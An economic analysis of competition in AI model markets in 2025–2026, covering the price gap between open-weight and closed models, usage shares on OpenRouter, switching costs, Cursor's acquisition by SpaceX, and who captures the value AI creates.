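Model developers mostly did not keep a margin against open-weight rivals in 2025. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models on OpenRouter that December. They estimated how the price of input tokens depends on a model's age, its developer, whether its weights are open, and its score on the Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of reasoning, science, programming and other skills. At the same score, an open-weight model cost 87% less than a closed one. Other versions of the estimate range from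 85% to 91%.

Yet open-weight models' share of tokens was about 25% in January 2025, peaked at 45% in August, and was back at 25% in December. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, which overlooks the August peak.

Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models processed 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 but earned only 4% of the revenue. Some customers paid more for a model that did worse on tests. GPT-4.1 was used far more than the open-weight Qwen 235B, although it cost $2.00 per million input tokens and answered 67% of the GPQA science questions correctly, while Qwen cost $0.18 and answered 75%.

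Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open-weight models. For each week, they identified the closed models that an open-weight model beat on both price and test score, then assumed that every customer of those closed models had switched. Average prices on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%, and average test scores would have risen by 14%. The same price cut across the worldwide market for metered tokens, worth $35.1 billion in 2025, would have saved customers about $24.8 billion.

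The $24.8 billion is better read as the value customers place on things other than test scores than as waste. The calculation also assumes customers paid full price for all input, although much of it may have been cached and discounted. Nagle and Yue also point out that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model instead.

They also estimated what users of open-weight models would have lost without them. Switching to the cheapest equally good closed model would have cost these users only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion. This estimate leaves out any effect of open-weight models on the prices of closed ones, which is the effect Garicano and Saa-Requejo care about. That effect was hard to see in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed ones.

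### Loyal to a developer, not to a model

Closed developers could not rely on staying ahead. The ten models that led OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its tokens, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the platform at some point that year. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best available combination of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that each stays in that group for only a few months.

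Individual customers switch models less than these figures suggest. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed three model releases on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took few tokens from any rival and seems to have attracted new use. If customers always moved to the best model at a given price, each release should have taken business from all its rivals.

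Fradkin concludes that models differ in kind as well as quality, so a developer can charge a markup without having the best model. Programmers kept choosing Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens, although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a programming test (72.9%, against 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning).

Business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud were even more loyal to one model. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. But Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm that also bought Claude elsewhere would look more loyal than it was. Fradkin found that models were mixed much more within individual programming and chat applications, where different users can pick different models.

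### How far OpenRouter represents the market

Most of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, which accounts for between 0.3% and 1.1% of the market for metered tokens on Nagle and Yue's estimates. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers who have chosen a service whose main attraction is that it makes switching easy. Its data exclude subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude, companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, and large companies that buy directly from a developer.

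Nagle and Yue expect these gaps to overstate the use of open-weight models. That seems right for large companies, which have the most reason to buy directly under a contract. The Azure data cover more established firms but end in June 2025. The 2026 version of the study, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only OpenRouter, where Demirer and colleagues still put the price gap at about 90%.

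OpenRouter is therefore a poor guide to market share but a good place to see what customers do when switching costs them almost nothing.

### Why customers paid more for the same test score

Tests may not measure what customers care about. A model can score well on science questions and still lose track of a long programming task or ignore part of an instruction. Developers may also overstate their results. A commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who co-wrote a proposal for a European AI laboratory, cited a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence that Chinese models do worse in independent tests and are falling further behind.

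Reliability varies more among sellers of open-weight models than of closed ones. A closed model comes from its developer or a few licensed clouds, which charge almost identical prices. Any inference provider can sell an open-weight model, sometimes with a shorter limit on text length or with rounded parameters. Speeds also differ widely. Demirer and colleagues found that 14% of providers were more than five times as fast as the slowest provider of the same model.

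Trust and data rules matter most to large organisations. A company may want a supplier it can hold responsible when something goes wrong, and a manager is unlikely to get into trouble for choosing OpenAI. A Chinese open-weight model does not send data to China if an American or European provider runs it, but Nagle and Yue also met organisations that believed it would. Some companies may want to avoid Chinese models anyway. Accounts that forbid providers to store their data supplied 22% of OpenRouter's revenue in 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, according to ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), a Chinese article on the platform's annual report.

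Finally, switching models is easy for a programmer but not for an organisation. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model has to test everything again with another, which takes staff time whatever the price of the tokens.

### The open-weight share in 2026

Customers became much less reluctant to use open-weight models in 2026, at least on platforms where switching is easy. Open-weight models processed 31% of tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Vercel's service for accessing many models showed the same trend, with a share of 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

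| Measure | Earlier share of open-weight models | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 31% (December 2025) | 78% (November) |
| Spending on OpenRouter | 4% (summer 2025) | just over 25% (November) |
| Business AI spending on Ramp | – | about 1% |

Nagle and Yue calculated the earlier spending figure for OpenRouter from list prices, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. However, the increase is too large to be explained by this difference in method.

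OpenRouter credits better open-weight models for the change. At the start of 2026 only a few developers had models that could work through long tasks on their own, but open-weight models gained that ability during the year. The speed of the change supports this explanation, because new models can succeed at tasks their predecessors failed only months earlier, while habits and misconceptions rarely disappear that quickly.

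Open-weight models get only a tiny share of spending on Ramp, whose customers are ordinary American businesses. Some of these businesses may buy open-weight tokens through a cloud platform or run the models themselves, which Ramp's data would not show. The rest of the gap between 1% and 25% is probably due to trust, contracts and the cost of switching.

So far, open-weight models have mostly taken new work rather than work that closed models already had. Total spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026. Closed models received nearly three-quarters of spending in late November, so their sales on the platform grew about sixfold even if they had received every dollar in January. If the shares of tokens and spending cover the same weeks, tokens from closed models sold for about ten times as much on average as tokens from open-weight models.

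Software development shows how open-weight and proprietary models can share a market. In October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 33% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used to write software, at an average of about $0.02 per million, and received about 9% of the spending. Claude Opus 5.5 processed 3.5% of the tokens, at $0.59 per million, and received 27% of the spending.

The trend is worse for Anthropic in programming, where its models were supposed to be hardest to replace. ifanr reports that the company's share of programming spending on OpenRouter fell from 76% in January to 39% in November. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together had 34%, up from 4% a year earlier. Anthropic's programming revenue on OpenRouter still quadrupled if programming grew as fast as the rest of the platform.

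### Few companies set the ceiling

The pressure on prices comes from a small number of companies, most of them Chinese. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are from China, and they supplied 87% of open-weight tokens in the last eight weeks of the data. DeepSeek alone supplied 65% in November. Meta's Llama models once accounted for a third of open-weight use and now account for less than 0.1%.

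Open-weight developers earn little relative to how much their models are used. Fifty inference providers sell DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at prices from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, and DeepSeek competes with all of them. The money for training has to come from investors, a parent company's other business or a revenue-sharing licence like Moonshot's.

If that money ran out, or if the developers stopped publishing their best models, the ceiling would not disappear immediately, because everyone could keep using the published weights. But it would weaken quickly as those models aged. In November, 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models less than three months old.

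Developers outside China could fill part of the gap. Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra was ninth in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in the week to December 7. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that politicians in Washington considered banning open weights but decided against it. Closed developers therefore cannot rely on open-weight competition weakening.

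### How much more a better model can cost

For a given task, the most a developer can charge is roughly

*rival's price + (rival's failure rate − own failure rate) × cost of a failure + cost of switching, per task*

The 20-step agent task costs $1.09 on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 89 cents on Kimi K3 at Moonshot's prices. If a failed attempt wastes ten minutes of a programmer who costs $60 an hour, each failure costs $10. Opus is then worth the extra 20 cents if it fails at least two fewer times per hundred tasks. The task might cost 2 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so Opus would have to fail at least 11 fewer times per hundred to be worth the difference.

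If the agent instead sorts customer emails and a mistake costs 50 cents to correct, Opus would have to fail 40 fewer times per 100 tasks than K3 to justify the same 20 cents. The amount a developer can charge for a small advantage therefore depends on how much mistakes cost, and it is almost nothing when they are cheap to correct.

Switching costs do least to protect developers from losing their largest customers. Suppose a company spends $50,000 to adapt its instructions and test a new model that saves 20 cents per task. If it runs 10,000 tasks a year, switching costs $5 per task in the first year, far more than it saves. If it runs a million, switching costs 5 cents per task and pays for itself in three months. The top 1% of firms on Ramp supply about 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so most of that revenue comes from customers who could afford to switch.

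### A lead of a few months

Under the formula, developers earn a margin only while their models are better. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. At any given time, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can. For tasks of under eight hours, Mozilla concludes that either kind is good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average of four months.

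The price cuts of 2026 mostly fit this account. They were deepest on OpenAI's cheapest and middle models, where open-weight models could already do the same work, and smaller on Anthropic's Opus and Fable. GPT-6.2 Sol now costs less than Kimi K3 at list price, so OpenAI has stayed competitive in the middle of the market, perhaps by giving up most of its margin there.

Customers on Ramp still spend most of their token budgets on the top models. Those models' prices still fell, but not mainly because of open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI cut the prices of Fable and Astra after Google released Gemini 4. According to ifanr, Anthropic had 68% of the four largest closed developers' business on OpenRouter in June. By September its share had fallen to 40%, against OpenAI's 39%, and Anthropic recovered to 52% after releasing Opus 5.5. Google went from 19% to 34% in two weeks in November. A developer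 four months ahead of open-weight models may be only a few weeks ahead of another closed developer.

### Paying to stay ahead

Developers can renew their lead by spending on the next model, but a few months of higher prices may not cover the cost. The $6 billion model in the earlier example needed five months to recover its cost, so an open-weight rival 4.4 months behind would arrive shortly before the developer broke even. The model would keep some customers at first, but the developer would probably have to cut its price before making any profit on it.

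Anthropic's accounts look more favourable so far. Garicano and Saa-Requejo noted in the spring that the company expected an operating profit of about $559 million on $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, but it earned far more. They also cited a report that it expected to make losses again later in the year. It did make a loss in the third quarter, but only because of the charge for its employees' donations.

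These accounts support the comparison with EMI more than they support the price ceiling. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, while its compute bill rose by $4.3 billion. At this stage, staying ahead costs Anthropic far more than competing on price. It can bear that cost because its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Its position would become more like EMI's if revenue growth slowed and it could not slow its spending.

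### Coding agents and the customers they hold

Developers can also try to keep customers by offering products that are harder to replace than a model. A programmer who uses Claude Code every day gets used to its commands and connects it to the company's files and tools. That may be one reason Claude Code kept its lead after its prices rose for businesses.

Flat-rate plans also help developers keep customers. In June, a $200 Claude plan included tokens worth up to $8,000 at list price. Kimi K3 launched at 60% of the price of Claude Opus 5, so if all those tokens came from Opus, the same number from K3 would have cost $4,800. No open-weight seller could match the plan for a heavy user. However, the discount reduces Anthropic's own margin.

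A popular product might also improve as more people use it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that developers could benefit from a learning curve, as Google did in search, where more searches led to better results and better results attracted more searches. They doubt this will work for most uses of AI, because business contracts usually forbid developers to train on customers' data, and closed developers' lead over open-weight ones in usage is much smaller than Google's lead over Microsoft in searches. They regard coding as a possible exception.

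Anthropic also cut its prices most for coding. Its September cut in the price of cached input for Fable mainly helped coding agents, and the company would not have needed it if it were sure of keeping programmers as customers. In August 2025, xAI's fast and cheap Grok Code Fast 1 had already displaced Claude as the most used model for programming on OpenRouter. Coding agents seem to help model developers keep customers but not maintain their prices.

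### Using models to build better models

A developer's most important advantage could be using its own models to speed up its research. If a better model helps to build the next one faster, the leader might pull further ahead with each release. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call this the extreme case of a learning curve. It would undermine their argument, because a four-month lag in open-weight models would soon mean a much larger gap in ability.

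Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, while for open-weight models it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. If using AI to do research shortened the closed models' doubling time to three months, and the open-weight pace stayed the same, the closed models' lead would instead grow from about 1.7 times to three times in ten months. Both calculations are rough. Part of the open-weight pace probably comes from copying the leading models, which open-weight developers could no longer do once they had caught up.

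So far, customers have received much of the benefit from this kind of progress. For example, OpenAI's July price cut for Luna was far larger than the savings GPT-5.6 Sol had helped it make. A developer can keep such savings only if its competitors cannot make similar ones, and Anthropic and Google also have strong models they could use to find them.

Open-weight developers can also use capable models, including their own, in their research. They can train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, to gain some of its ability without the cost of the original research. A closed developer could prevent most of this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would then earn nothing from selling that model's tokens.

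## Could application companies and customers take most of the gains?

If, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect, model developers do not capture the value that AI creates, application companies could keep some of it as profit. Their customers could receive the rest as lower prices, better products and free services.

### Who profits from an invention

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece revises his 1986 paper on why inventors often earn less than the companies that copy them. He starts with how easy an invention is to copy. Coca-Cola can keep its recipe secret, and patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but most inventions have weaker protection.

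He then asks who owns the other things needed to sell the invention, which he calls complementary assets. Some are generic, such as the many factories that could make a new running shoe. Others are specialised, and only a few companies have them. When an invention is easy to copy and needs a specialised asset, the inventor and imitators must all deal with that asset's owner, who can take most of the profit.

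Another explanation for EMI's failure with the CT scanner, besides the cost of staying ahead, is that hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and EMI could not provide them. More spending on research would not have solved that problem. General Electric already sold and serviced medical equipment. It began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner such as Siemens.

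Teece adds that complementary assets matter most once buyers have settled on one design. Companies then shift from competing over what the product should be to competing on price. The token price cuts of 2026 look more like this later stage.

### The same test for AI

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) apply Teece's account to model developers in *Old Moats for New Models*. They think patents protect models poorly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Secrecy works better, because a developer can hide its model's parameters, its training data and much of its practical know-how.

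But companies cannot always keep their secrets. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its first Llama model, someone posted the parameters online. Researchers released a string of improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and universities were derived from Llama.

Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect six complementary assets to decide who wins: computing power, the ability to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback that improves the model. Large technology companies hold most of these. Azoulay and colleagues predict that a few companies will dominate model development and that start-ups will mostly build applications, as they do for smartphones. They see poor prospects for competition among model developers and somewhat better prospects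 among application companies.

Revenue has become about as concentrated as they predicted. According to a 2026 headline in The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI had 89% of AI start-ups' revenue. But entry has been easier than they predicted, as the OECD's figures on leading developers showed. They thought the best hope for open competition was a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, that would publish its models to weaken its rivals. Chinese developers have largely taken over that role.

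Computing power has stayed scarce, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. By Teece's reasoning, the profit should go to the owners of the scarce asset, and in 2026 most of it went to chip makers.

### What application companies can defend

A hospital wants software rather than tokens. The software must work with its patient records, follow its privacy rules and come with support when it fails. An application company that provides this owns the kind of specialised asset Teece describes. If several models can do the work, the company can also make their developers compete for its business, as Spellbook did when it moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI.

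An application company's weakness is that model developers may sell competing products and also set its main cost. This matters more when tokens take up a larger share of the price it charges. Suppose two companies each charge $100 and have no direct costs except tokens. The first pays $20 for tokens and the second pays $90.

| What happens | Gross margin, $20 of tokens | Gross margin, $90 of tokens |
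|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80% | 10% |
| Token prices rise 10% | 78% | 1% |
| A developer's rival product forces a 15% price cut | 76% | −6% |
| Token prices halve and the company keeps its price | 90% | 55% |

The second company gains far more from cheaper tokens, but only if it can keep charging the same price. Its rivals also pay less for tokens, so it will probably have to lower its price.

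### Cursor before its sale

Cursor, one of the most successful AI application companies, resembled the second company in the table. The Information reports that its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.7 billion by the spring of 2026. In the quarter ending in January its gross margin was −23%, so it paid $1.23 in direct costs for every dollar it took in. The margin turned positive only later that spring. Newcomer gives 70% to 80% as the usual range for business software. To go from −23% to 75% at the same prices, Cursor would have had to cut its direct costs by about four-fifths.

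Au Yeung (2025) noted in *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?* that Cursor's suppliers were competing with it for the same programmers. Heavy users on Anthropic's flat-rate plans paid less for Claude than Cursor did for the same usage.

Better models also made Cursor's product less useful, because programmers who no longer had to check every line of code had less need for an editor built for that. QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, reports that some staff found over the New Year holiday that Claude Opus 4.5 could turn a general instruction into finished code. Staff returned from the break to a meeting titled "War Time".

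Cursor decided to put its own model first, which would make it less dependent on its suppliers and give it more control over its margins, according to IDC (2026). The change required a great deal of compute. In April 2026 SpaceX, the owner of xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor, and it completed the purchase on August 14 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts the price at 15 times annualised revenue.

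Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed end date of November 12. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. A Cursor co-founder said OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). An application company that used OpenAI for most of its work would have had 11 weeks to replace it.

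Cursor's shareholders still received $60 billion of SpaceX shares for a company that had barely begun to earn a gross profit. SpaceX was paying for customers, engineers and a large record of how programmers edit code, all of which xAI needed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. These are complementary assets in Teece's sense, and the price reflects what SpaceX hopes to earn from them rather than Cursor's past earnings.

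Programming is also the field where model developers compete hardest with their own customers. An application company should find it easier to keep a margin if it works in a field that developers have not entered, or if it spends little on tokens.

### How competition passes the gains on

The earlier example of contract software shows how a gain can move down the line. The software saves a law firm $100 per contract and costs it $20. Suppose that competing software companies then bring the price down to $10, and that rival law firms buy the software too and cut their fees to win clients. The $100 is divided like this:

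| Stage | Software company and its suppliers | Law firm | Law firm's client |
|---|---|---|---|
| One software company, one law firm using it | $20 | $80 | $0 |
| Several software companies compete | $10 | $90 | $0 |
| Rival law firms use it too and cut their fees | $10 | $0 | $90 |

The law firm ends up no better off, but it can't give up the software, because it would then have to match its rivals' lower fees while bearing its old costs. Apollo's finding that companies outside the technology sector had earned no financial return from AI is therefore hard to interpret. Their profits would stay flat whether AI did little for them or did a lot and competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers.

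Productivity figures can help to tell these cases apart, because they count output and not profit. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reviews studies up to March 2026 and sees signs of gains from AI in the latest figures for the whole economy, after finding them earlier only in studies of particular jobs. Economists still disagree about how large the gains will become, as Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*

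Some gains reach buyers immediately. For example, the credits in GitHub's $10 plan covered six 20-step agent tasks on Claude Opus in July and nine in November.

### Nordhaus's 2%

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators across the American economy kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with prices and profits in private business outside farming. If companies keep the savings from a cheaper way of working, their profits rise, and if they pass the savings on, prices fall along with costs. He concluded that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up.

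Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year, and the innovator keeps $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. After 15 years it has kept about $34 out of $1,500, or 2.3%, ignoring interest. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the gains.

The estimate is a limited guide to AI. It is an average, and some innovators keep much more than others. It counts only profit above the normal return on investment, so a compute provider that earned an ordinary return on a trillion dollars of data centres would count as having kept nothing. It also treats all productivity growth as the result of innovation, and its data end before Google and Facebook earned most of their profits.

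AI does not fit the 2.2% average so far. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia earns an operating profit of about $310 billion a year. If that were 2.2% of the value AI creates, AI would have to be worth about $14 trillion a year, nearly half of what the American economy produces. Even at Nordhaus's first-year share of 7%, it would have to be worth $4.4 trillion a year. Either Nvidia is keeping an unusually large share or its customers are paying in advance for gains that have yet to arrive, and probably both are true.

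### What users gain beyond what they pay

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for AI chatbots in the United States. In March 2026 the researchers asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money, chosen at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who refused each amount to draw a demand curve, which gives an average value of $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million adult users and 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

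They compare this with an estimated $14.2 billion of revenue from consumers worldwide in 2025, a twelfth as much. An earlier estimate by two members of the team, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue. The most recent estimate, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

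A minority of users account for most of the total value. The median user would give up the tools for about $11 a month. If everyone valued them at that, the total would be about $16 billion, close to the revenue figure. The average is the right basis for a total, but it depends on the highest answers, and nobody in the survey actually had to go without a chatbot. The total could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation counts no value above that.

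The revenue figure in the comparison is out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though much of it came from businesses and other countries. Customers probably still gain far more from chatbots than they pay for them, but no longer 12 times as much.

Some of this surplus exists only because investors pay for free use. PitchBook estimates that a free user costs OpenAI about $3 a year. If that is right, the subsidised part is small, because the median American user values the tools at more than $130 a year.

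Users can gain much more than they pay because they have alternatives. The survey asked about giving up every chatbot at once, but someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude, so no single company can charge close to the full $124.50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different chatbots, which also suggests that most people see them as substitutes.

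### Earlier building booms

In several earlier booms, investors paid for equipment that mostly benefited other people.

| Boom | Who lost money | Who profited |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Shareholders, as railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850 | Building contractors, then passengers and businesses that shipped goods |
| Fibre-optic cable, late 1990s | Investors in cable owners such as Global Crossing, bankrupt in 2002, and in equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel | Internet companies and their users, who got cheap capacity |
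| American airlines after 1978, when the government began to free fares | Shareholders of many airlines, including Pan Am and Eastern | Passengers, whose fares roughly halved after inflation over the following decades |
| Cloud computing, from 2006 | Late entrants such as HP, which closed its public cloud in 2016 | Amazon and Microsoft, and start-ups that no longer had to buy servers |

AI data centres, like railways, require companies to spend heavily years before they know how many customers they will have. Railway shareholders lost money even though a finished line often had little competition between the towns it served. Model developers lack that protection because they can all sell to the same customers. Railway track lasted for decades, so later generations benefited from lines that had ruined their first investors. Chips age much faster, so if AI companies overbuild, only the buildings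 and power connections will last.

The financing of AI most closely resembles that of the fibre boom. Cable companies borrowed against expected traffic, and Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their equipment, much as Nvidia now invests in companies that buy its chips. Better equipment then multiplied the amount of data each fibre could carry, so capacity outran demand even without new cables. New chips and software similarly raise the output of data centres. But much of the fibre lay unused from the start, whereas in late 2026 customers were still paying high rents for four-year-old chips.

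Companies that sell tokens resemble airlines in two ways. An idle hour of computing is worthless once it has passed, like an empty seat after take-off, and customers can compare prices easily. This pushes each company to sell its spare capacity cheaply, and its rivals to match the price. But seats on rival airlines are much alike, while programmers have often paid more for the model they prefer. AI companies can also win back customers every few months by releasing a much better model, and airlines can't improve their seats that often.

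Cloud computing is the hopeful precedent for model developers, because Amazon cut its prices dozens of times and still made large profits. Its cloud business had an operating margin of about 17% when Amazon first published the results in 2015, and the margin later passed 30%. Amazon's costs fell as it grew, which could also happen to a large model developer. But its customers stayed partly because moving their databases and software elsewhere takes months, and moving to another model is easier. Developers are trying to sell agents that hold a company's files, permissions and past work, which would be much harder to replace. Established software companies already hold many of those records, so they start with an advantage that Cursor never had.
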